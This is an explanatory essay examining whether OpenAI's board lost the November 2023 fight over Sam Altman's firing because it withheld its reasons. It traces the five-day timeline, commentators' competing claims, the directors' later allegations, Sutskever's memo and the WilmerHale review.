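# Did OpenAI's board lose the November 2023 fight because it did not explain itself?

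## What did the board say and do between 17 and 22 November 2023?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him agreed to step down.

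One common explanation of this defeat, the silence view, is that the board lost because it did not explain why it fired Altman. Whether the board was right to fire him is a separate question, because a board can have excellent grounds and still lose.

### The nonprofit and its six directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can reason the way humans do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft later committed about $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole structure, could dismiss the chief executive, and had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

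In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier in the year. The board had clashed with Altman over who should replace them, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people and syndicated in the Star-Advertiser.

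Sutskever's vote was decisive because the board had only six members. On 16 November, he and the three independent directors voted on a 15-minute video call to remove Altman. The other two directors were absent. For events after that vote, "the board" means the four who voted.

### Friday: a charge without particulars

Around noon Pacific time on 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel and learned that the board had fired him. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision shortly afterwards and gave the reason in two sentences. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The board therefore "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".

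The rest of the text praised Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and new interim chief executive, restated the mission and thanked Altman for his contributions. It gave no example of the lack of candour. Readers could not tell whether the trouble concerned money, safety, personal conduct or something else, and began guessing at once.

The board gave hardly anyone warning. Murati had heard the night before. Microsoft learned one minute before the announcement and other investors found out from social media, according to the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), another syndicated New York Times report. Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement, which said he would stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

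Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, called Murati to ask for the board's reasoning, but she had no answers. He then called D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo replied "No" and, the Star-Advertiser reported, otherwise spoke in generalities.

That afternoon the board held a call with about 15 OpenAI executives. The directors told them that Altman had lied to the board, a stronger word than they had used in public, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and said it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner answered that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's obligations, but a disastrous answer to people who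 had just asked what their boss had done. Employees cited it against the board in a letter three days later.

Accounts differ slightly on what the executives demanded. In the Star-Advertiser's version, they insisted that the board resign that night or they would all leave. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that at one meeting Murati and the other executives gave the board 30 minutes to either explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit. The difference matters for the silence view because, in Hagey's version, the board could have met the demand by explaining the firing, and it did not. The executive team did not quit together that night, so the deadline was at least partly a bluff.

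Murati was among those demanding reasons, even though the board had just put her in charge. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *OpenAI #12* that, by Hagey's account, the directors had asked her to take the job without telling her why they had fired Altman.

Sutskever spoke to staff at an all-hands meeting. Most accounts place it on Friday, though Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written by the journalist Casey Newton that Monday, puts it on Saturday. When asked about the word "coup", Sutskever said he could understand why people chose it but disagreed, and described the removal as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". He conceded that the board had not removed Altman in an ideal way. Some employees inferred from the talk of mission that the board thought Altman was developing the technology too fast. No board member had told them this,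 and it was a different complaint from dishonesty.

### Saturday: the Lightcap memo

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who was not a director, gave the next account of the reasons in a memo to staff. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed the memo in full. Lightcap wrote that after "multiple conversations with the board", the leadership could "say definitively" that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He attributed the decision to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

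Lightcap's memo is second-hand evidence from an executive who told staff in it that he shared their concerns about the process. It also changed the charge, since the board had accused Altman of misleading it, while a breakdown in communication could be either side's fault. But the directors did not publicly correct the memo, and for most employees and reporters it was the most specific account available.

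By then the board was negotiating. Just before 8 a.m. D'Angelo and McCauley had phoned Altman to ask him to help stabilise the company. Murati told the board that she could not go on as interim chief executive. The directors were open to Altman's return if they could first add new board members who could keep him in check. Senior executives, including Murati, wanted the existing board to resign as part of any deal, Fortune (2023) reported. Another obstacle, according to press reports, was whether the directors would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing, which would have been hard to reconcile with what they had published on Friday.

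The board's negotiations with Altman made its charge against him harder to believe. In a text message to Murati, Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if it was so sure he had to go.

### Sunday: a memo, two examples and a new chief executive

Altman's side told the board to resign by 10 a.m. on Sunday or lose everyone. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo spent the day in meetings from their homes. They could not agree with Altman on new directors, and they argued about whether he should rejoin the board and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the board gave up on a deal and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

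The board also sent staff a memo under the names of all four directors. The Deccan Herald quoted its central claim, that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. The directors added that Altman had lost their trust and that removing him was the only way to defend the mission. Staff had spent two days asking for facts, but the memo cited no specific incident and repeated Friday's charge at slightly greater length.

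Employees did hear two examples that day. Business Insider reported that Sutskever had passed them on from the independent directors. One was that Altman had given two people at OpenAI the same project, and the other was that he had given two board members different opinions about a member of staff. Employees found the examples baffling, and many were angry that the board had put the company at risk over them.

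It is easy to see why. Giving two people one project sounds like ordinary bad management, and on its face has nothing to do with candour towards a board. The second example does fit the charge, since a chief executive who tells directors different things about the same person is misleading at least one of them. But the staff heard it without the names or any account of what hung on it, and in that form it was very small. (The board's fuller reasons, and the long memo Sutskever had written for the independent directors before the firing, were still private.)

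Shear held a staff meeting at the office that night. About a dozen people came, the Star-Advertiser reported, and employees filled the company's Slack channel with middle-finger emojis.

The board did give Mira Murati a fuller explanation. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes text messages that became exhibits in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. In one of them, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Field dates the exchange to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but it probably took place on Sunday evening Pacific time, because Murati was still describing Shear's appointment as something the board wanted done "tonight". The board therefore told Murati nothing at the start of the weekend but had given her its reasons by the end. They did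 not persuade her. She texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's memo, and told Altman she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

At about one in the morning Shear posted a long message on X, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced. In a postscript he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what it was. Replies in the archived copy of Shear (2023) include "can you share the board's reasoning?" and "What was it then? Asking for humanity."

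In the same post, written on his first day, the chief executive the board had chosen said the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly" and promised an independent investigator within 30 days.

Newton, in Platformer, compared the official statements and concluded that together they all but exonerated Altman. That seems to describe accurately how they read on Monday morning. Lightcap had ruled out finance, business practice, safety and security as reasons for the firing, and Shear had also ruled out a safety dispute. The remaining explanation was that Altman had not been "candid", and the statements gave no details of what he had been less than candid about.

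### Monday: the employee letter

Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. At 4:30 a.m. a frightened OpenAI employee phoned D'Angelo and told him that the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes. D'Angelo hung up. A few hours later the employee letter was public.

The letter is often remembered as a demand for reasons, and it does contain one complaint of that kind. The signatories wrote that, despite many requests for specific facts, the directors had "never provided any written evidence". They were not claiming that the board had told the executives nothing, because they also wrote that OpenAI's leadership team had "carefully listened" to the directors' concerns.

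The signatories devoted most of the letter to other matters. They attacked the way the board had fired Altman, called the directors incompetent, accused them of negotiating in bad faith and objected to their replacing Murati. They also repeated Toner's remark from Friday in a stronger form, with "would be consistent with the mission" in place of her "could be consistent". They said they might resign and join Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Their conditions did not include publishing the evidence.

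The number of signatures grew throughout Monday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported around 500 at the outset. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 650 by 11:45 a.m., more than 700 by 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 by 6:58 p.m. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first and Lightcap's second.

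The twelfth name was Sutskever's. That morning he posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported the reversal within hours in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. His name was now on a letter demanding that every director resign, himself included, although it had been on the memo defending the firing the night before. He regretted taking part but did not withdraw the accusation against Altman.

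The three independent directors held out through Monday. A person with knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that they were willing to see whether the staff would really leave. Meanwhile, investors looked into legal action. Late that night Anna Makanju, the vice-president of global affairs, wrote to employees that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

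On Tuesday 21 November D'Angelo and Altman talked directly. D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. By late that day they had a deal. Altman would return as chief executive but not to the board, and he accepted an independent investigation into his leadership and dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the new board, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other members.

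OpenAI announced the "agreement in principle" on X early on Wednesday, Eastern time (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). The post did not mention the charge of 17 November. Altman was unhappy about that too. Weeks later he was still pressing the new board to clear his name, and he texted the investor Ron Conway that "They really want silence".

The directors did give some reasons. They made a general charge in public and repeated it to the staff in writing. Privately, they told executives that Altman had lied, let Sutskever offer employees two weak examples, and went through their case with Murati. But they never gave the public or the employees an account of specific incidents, backed by evidence. The claim that the board "did not explain itself" can accurately mean, at most, that it gave no such account.

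## Who says that silence lost the fight, and what exactly do they claim?

Nearly everyone who wrote about the firing complained that the board kept quiet, but they meant different things. Some made only the factual claim that the board never gave an adequate explanation. Others meant that Altman came back because the board didn't explain itself. This causal claim is the silence view, and it depends on what would have happened if the directors had said more. Still others meant that the board owed people an explanation, whether or not one would have helped.

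Some of these claims can be true while others are false, though commentators often treat them as one. A board can keep quiet and lose a fight it would have lost anyway. It can also owe its staff an explanation even if that explanation would have persuaded none of them.

Hardly anyone disputes that the board failed to explain itself, not even people sympathetic to the directors. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to get the most good out of each charitable dollar. On that movement's forum, a commenter in the thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* called the lack of communication an "own goal", but cautioned that nobody knew what would have happened otherwise. The claim that silence caused the board's defeat is much harder to establish, and some of the people who make it most firmly have hedged or denied it at other times.

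### Mowshowitz changes his mind

Zvi Mowshowitz has written about the affair repeatedly since the weekend it happened. On 20 November 2023, hours after the employee letter appeared, he called the removal "massively botched", whatever the justification for it. He wrote that the directors either had good reasons and needed to share them, or had none. He was criticizing the board's competence and its handling of what it owed people. The fight was still going on, so he could not yet say why the board lost.

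Two days later, after the board had agreed to take Altman back, Mowshowitz wrote that it had "utterly failed in its communications", and listed reasons he thought it could reasonably have given. He said "we will never know" whether they would have won over enough of the employees. He also thought the few examples the staff did hear were worse than nothing, so he cannot have believed that just any explanation would do. And he gave much of the credit to Altman, who he thought had played the communication and political games "masterfully".

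By 30 November Mowshowitz was more willing to guess. If the board had not botched the execution and had had "more gravitas", he wrote in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, "I think things go differently." He added that if the new directors investigated Altman and fired him again, which he did not expect, they would handle it very differently and he would predict a very different result. This causal claim is only partly about silence, because gravitas depends on who the directors are. Larry Summers would have had more of it than Helen Toner even if both had said nothing.

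In May 2024, after Toner had described some of Altman's conduct in a podcast interview, Mowshowitz wrote that essentially everyone agreed that the board had needed to give a real explanation, that it had not done so, and that this failure had doomed the attempt, "whether or not it had a shot anyway".

That last clause changes the claim a great deal. A student who stays away from an exam fails it, whether or not he would have passed, and it is fair to say that staying away is why he failed. But nobody learns from this that he could have passed. In the same way, Mowshowitz was saying that silence was enough to lose the fight, and leaving open whether an explanation could have won it. (He was also wrong about "everyone", since at least one prominent journalist had already written that good communication would not have saved the board.)

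Mowshowitz made bolder claims in his 2025 posts. That spring, after Keach Hagey's reporting appeared, he wrote that Altman won "because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well", which is nearly the opposite of "masterfully". He now pointed to unforced errors on Altman's side, above all letting three friendly directors leave the board without replacing them. He also wrote that silence led to the board's defeat because its poor communication turned Murati against it and the employees then backed Altman.

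In the same post, Mowshowitz warns readers not to dwell on any of this. He thinks a story about incompetent directors distracts from Altman's conduct, because those directors have gone and Altman still runs the company. He still believes they lost through their own mistakes, but he thinks that matters less than why they fired him.

He made the strongest version of this claim late that year, after lawyers had questioned Sutskever under oath. He wrote in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* that if the people behind the firing had been forthcoming about their reasons from the start "and otherwise executed well, it would have worked", and Murati could have been chief executive. He wrote that he "continue[d] to think" this, though in November 2023 he had said nobody would ever know.

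He had also counted Murati and Sutskever among the silent, writing that they refused during the fight to tell the employees or the world what had upset them. He called the combination of failures "fatal" and singled out Murati's refusal to back the board after she had helped start the process. If he is right, a longer press release from the directors might not have been enough, because the employees needed to hear the case from executives they already trusted.

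The new evidence only partly justified the new confidence. Sutskever's testimony showed that there had been a lot to disclose, which was not obvious in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence of how some 770 employees would have reacted to the disclosure. "Otherwise executed well" also covers much more than giving reasons, including preparing Murati, warning Microsoft and choosing a better moment.

### The journalists

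Casey Newton wrote the best-known short statement of the view that silence lost the board the fight. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, published on 27 November 2023, he wrote that whatever reasons the directors had for not being specific, "in the end their silence doomed them". He called it conventional wisdom that the board had overplayed its hand and communicated terribly, and said he basically agreed.

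A week earlier, in Platformer on 20 November, Newton had argued that the directors' silence had made Altman the hero of the story, but also that they could not have beaten him however well they put their case, because ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for the staff and Altman was popular. He did not explain why his view changed. Taken at face value, the two columns contradict each other on whether talking would have helped, though they can be reconciled if "doomed" is read loosely to mean that silence made a likely defeat certain.

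Newton also doubted that the board had lost outright. He argued that it had won the concessions in the settlement by resisting the demand that every director leave. According to his sources, those concessions included some say for the departing directors over their successors. "It's not nothing", he concluded. If he is right, those who blame the board's silence have to explain why it failed to keep Altman out, and cannot treat the settlement as total surrender.

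Axios' *OpenAI's saga highlights dangers of communication failures* (2023) made all three claims with few reservations. It argued that the board nearly destroyed the company by not communicating clearly with employees, investors or the media, and that the directors were brought down by the same fault they had accused Altman of. Megan Shattuck, who advises boards at the search firm Diversified Search Group, made the claim about duty, saying that a decision this big needs sound reasoning and that a board has to communicate that reasoning "clearly to all audiences". But the article also quoted another consultant, Brian Ellner, who compared OpenAI with Twitter after Elon Musk's takeover. His lesson, which applies however much a board communicates, was that companies underestimate how much power their staff have.

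Governance specialists were less inclined to single out silence. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), published in Fortune while the fight was still on, collected their criticisms: an odd structure, a small and inexperienced board, a chairman left out of the decision, a clumsy Friday-afternoon announcement and a failure to bring investors along. The list did not include the failure to give reasons, though two of the five come close to it. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, said the timing deprived employees of conversations that might have reassured them. She also thought the board might have made the right decision and undermined it by carrying it out poorly. Mowshowitz came to hold much the same position.

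### Two employees on what the board owed

The reaction of OpenAI's staff mattered most. Two employees wrote publicly about the board's obligations, and they disagree.

Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts on X under that pseudonym, accepted that the board should have the power to fire the chief executive. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced on 30 November 2023, Roon wrote that the board has a "red button" but must also explain why its decisions benefit humanity. That is a demanding standard for a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission, because the board could not meet it just by proving that Altman misled someone.

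Roon then claimed that a board that fails to explain itself will face a revolt by employees, customers and partners, and that the staff could not have moved elsewhere as one body if the board had shown "even a modicum of respect or good reasoning". This is about as strong as the silence view gets, because it implies that very little would have been enough to prevent the collective move. Roon saw the revolt from inside, which gives the claim some weight, but it is still one employee's guess about what hundreds of colleagues would have accepted. The claim is also ambiguous, because "respect" might have meant consulting people first, which is separate from giving reasons. When Toner did offer examples in May 2024, Roon asked how they were damning.

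Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the board had a duty to explain itself, without relying on the claim that its silence made it lose. In May 2024 he wrote that the directors had meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized". He thought they had been wrong to fire Altman because the problems were not severe enough, though he acknowledged that this had not been obvious. He argued that even if the firing had been justified, the directors would have owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only its employees.

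That breadth fits what he had written just after the crisis. Achiam (2023) argued that AI safety is a negotiation over acceptable risk, that everyone affected by the technology is a party to it, and that people can take part only if they know what is going on. He praised Altman for drawing the public in and for being "basically responsible and candid" in public about the risks. This praise did not answer the board's accusation that Altman had lacked candour with his directors.

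Achiam wanted an explanation, but his later views also make it harder to argue that one would have won the board the fight. In late 2025, when Sutskever's allegations were public and much of the explanation had emerged, he still held that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone". He may be unusual, and two years of Altman's leadership had passed, but his example shows that a person can sincerely demand reasons and then reject them.

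### How silence is supposed to have done the damage

The usual account begins with the vagueness of the announcement. "Not consistently candid" could mean fraud or office politics, and once OpenAI's executives had ruled out the more serious possibilities, the phrase began to sound like a description of chief executives in general. The Verge's *OpenAI is low on Toner* (2023) still treated it that way in December, after Toner gave the Wall Street Journal an interview in which she offered no specific reason for the firing. The writer joked that if being "full of shit" were a firing offence, everyone in the Fortune 500 would be looking for a new job.

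Next, other people fill the gap. Newton's column *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (29 November 2023) described an "information vacuum" that had drawn in conspiracy theories and far-flung rumours. Newton believed that the board had acted within its rights, and that it had hoped for more time to explain its reasoning in detail before the threat of mass resignations forced a compromise. Meanwhile, he thought Altman's constant posting made him look like a deposed elected leader about to return on a wave of popularity.

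The most influential of the rival stories was that safety campaigners, or effective altruists, had staged a coup to slow the company down. It seemed plausible because two directors had ties to effective altruism, the movement's reputation had collapsed the year before with the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Sutskever had defended the firing by talking about OpenAI's mission. MacLellan reported a version of the story as one leading theory. Goldman's CNN analysis, *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, stated as fact that the directors fired Altman for moving too fast because they feared OpenAI was building the equivalent of a nuclear bomb. A few lines later, Goldman faulted the directors for acting "opaquely", despite having just stated their motive as fact.

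People on several sides later contradicted this story. When she resigned on 29 November, Toner said the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Mowshowitz reports that Murati, by then back on Altman's side, also said the dispute had nothing to do with safety. At the Musk trial in 2026, Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, Robertson and Lopatto reported. One of her complaints was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but objecting to being misled about safety is different from plotting to stop the work.

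Another story concerned a secret breakthrough. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two sources who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was Q* ("Q-star"), a model that could solve basic maths problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* pointed out. A source had told The Verge that the board never received it, and Platformer reported the same. Vague talk of a hidden advance had circulated over the weekend, but the Reuters report came too late to help bring about Altman's return, which it describes as already settled.

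The third story was that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, because his company Quora ran Poe, a platform for AI chatbots, while OpenAI sold its own chatbots. Altman (2023) rejected this accusation on 30 November, writing that D'Angelo had always been very clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had even offered to leave the board. Altman's account is good evidence, since he had more reason than most people to resent D'Angelo's vote, but it is not perfect, because D'Angelo was by then one of three directors supervising him.

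Some rumours were unfavourable to Altman. In the same week, Musk shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". Platformer's sources said the board had never received that letter either.

In the last stage, people judge the board by these stories. Gary Marcus, a former academic and a frequent critic of Altman, described how commentators did this. On X, many people blamed D'Angelo's supposed conflict. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote of a palace coup over a difference of opinion and called the directors "a clod of a board". The writer Mike Solana's theory, in Marcus's paraphrase, was that Toner was a communist. Marcus complained that none of them took seriously the dull possibility that the board had meant what it said. He admits that Swisher half persuaded him for a while, until he read that Altman was holding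 out for a statement absolving him of wrongdoing and began to wonder why Altman needed one.

Marcus thought the terms of the settlement also supported the board, since Altman would hardly have given up his seat and accepted an investigation if there were nothing to the charge. That argument is weak, because people will concede a lot to get their jobs back. The reporting that followed gave him stronger evidence. By May 2024, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Marcus could credit the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, The New Yorker and others with documenting Altman's moves against Toner. He also argued that Swisher's friendship with Altman had coloured her coverage. If he was right about that, silence was not the only reason for the board's bad press, and a detailed explanation might not have changed her mind.

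The account is weakest where it links the rumours to the staff. Some employees did suspect a quarrel over safety, and Toner's remark about the company's destruction must have encouraged them. But the employee letter complains of missing evidence and does not mention effective altruism, Q* or Poe. If the board's silence turned employees against it, the rumours probably played little part. The employees had asked what Altman had done, and the board had not told them.

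## What were the board's reasons, and why did it not give them?

The directors could have told the employees quite a lot. Their reasons came out piecemeal over the next two and a half years, through leaks to reporters, Toner's May 2024 podcast interview, Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman, and testimony for the Musk trial. The allegations range from serious to thin. Altman and OpenAI have mostly answered them in general terms.

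### What the directors held against Altman

The allegation closest to the board's charge of 17 November is that Altman misrepresented one director's view of Toner to other directors. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to set off. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman told Toner the paper could cause problems. He then lobbied other directors to remove her. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), he told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". When directors asked McCauley about the claim, she called it "absolutely false", the Star-Advertiser reported.

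An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but gave no alternative version. The denial is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Altman, while negotiating his return, offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views. The dispute is about what Altman said about McCauley. He hadn't invented the opposition to Toner. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had thought publishing the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing her.

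Two further allegations concern the joint safety board, which reviewed new models before release. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Altman also allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, to skip the review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so.

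Murati has since backed the second story under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that lawyers asked Murati whether Altman told the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. She answered "no". Her testimony makes this one of the best-supported items on the list. But Altman made that statement to Murati, whereas the announcement accused him of misleading the board.

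Microsoft released an early version of the technology in India, as a test, before the required safety review was complete, and Altman did not mention it in many hours of briefing the directors. McCauley heard of it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". This account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. In his earlier summary of Hagey, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had *allowed* Microsoft to run the test, which would be much worse than failing to report it.

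The last two allegations are about things the board learned late. Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment vehicle, and Toner said he had not told the directors this while presenting himself as an independent board member. Altman said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. Toner also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, a claim Fortune (2024) quickly reported. The Daily Journal reported that she repeated it under oath in 2026 and added that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things".

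The ChatGPT story is the most quotable of the examples and probably the weakest. OpenAI released the chatbot quietly as a research preview, and hardly anyone there foresaw what would happen. Toner later clarified that she was accusing Altman of withholding information about the launch and the fund, not of lying about them. The phrase "not consistently candid" covers both withholding and lying, but the directors told executives on Friday that he had "lied", which describes only some of the conduct they objected to.

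Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, reported that Altman disagreed at the trial with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. The jury later sided with him and OpenAI against Musk, but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors also had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, who described how it came about in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. The first page of the memo he put together accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

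He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. It seemed feasible only after several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had her own grievances. By Hagey's account, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she complained about Altman's management, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and continued until she said she would not take her feedback to the board. The memo covers this episode under a heading about "subtle retaliation".

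The New Yorker reported that the file was about seventy pages long, while the deposition gives its length as 52. Sutskever testified that he also wrote and sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman, and the New Yorker's description covers material on both Altman and Brockman. The longer figure probably counts both memos, though nobody has confirmed this.

OpenAI's lawyer then took Sutskever through the memo's contents, and his answers suggested that he had not checked them enough. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Lightcap, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, says that he asked Altman to choose between two jobs and did not fire him.) Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly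 misreported. When asked why he had not approached the people the memo named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also did not know of any director who had followed up the memo's suggestions of people to talk to.

Some of the incidents were also rather small. One of the "lies" was that Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another entry concerned Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should have refused outright.

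Sutskever did not disown the memo. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". If the board had published the memo in November 2023, Altman's side could have started asking the same questions that afternoon, with Kwon and Lightcap available to answer for themselves.

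### What the official review found

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary is more favorable to the old board than its reputation suggests, but it also contains the most damaging criticism of that board.

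WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", so the directors had given their real reason, however briefly. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust. It ruled out worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was developing them, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and business partners. These findings count against both the theory that the board acted over safety and the suspicion that it was concealing a financial scandal.

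WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That phrase means only that the board had a choice, though people often read it as an acquittal. The more serious finding is that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever's deposition supports this.

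Toner and McCauley made their case publicly in The Economist in May 2024, accusing Altman of undermining the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", as The Decoder reported. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account. They pointed to the review and said they had found Altman forthcoming with them. Their experience is some evidence, but it dates from after Altman's return, when he had good reason to be careful with his board. When Toner gave her examples on the podcast, Taylor repeated the review's conclusions and said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter, but he did not dispute the examples one by one.

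Nobody outside OpenAI can check the review, because the company released only the summary. Farrow and Marantz found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company had disclosed. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing questions about the review's integrity might make another investigation necessary.

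Mowshowitz, who relays all this, goes too far in calling the inquiry "mostly fake", because a law firm can do honest work that its client never publishes. But the new board gave the public little more evidence for keeping Altman than the old board had given for firing him.

### Why the directors held the reasons back

No single explanation covers the whole period from the vote on 16 November to the settlement five days later. The evidence for the proposed explanations ranges from sworn testimony to guesswork.

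Fear of Altman is the best-supported explanation for the board's secrecy. Sutskever swore that he kept the memo from Altman because, had Altman known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Toner, one of the directors involved, said in 2024 that they expected Altman to fight them hard if he learned of the plan, and so could tell almost nobody except their lawyers. According to Hagey's sources, as told by Al-Sibai in *Trial by Fire*, the directors even worried that Sutskever might be testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf.

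The need to keep the plan from Altman explains why nobody warned Microsoft, but it explains very little of the board's silence after noon on Friday, when he knew. By Toner's account, the directors had been considering the removal for more than a month. They kept that secret, so they could also have secretly drafted a statement of their reasons.

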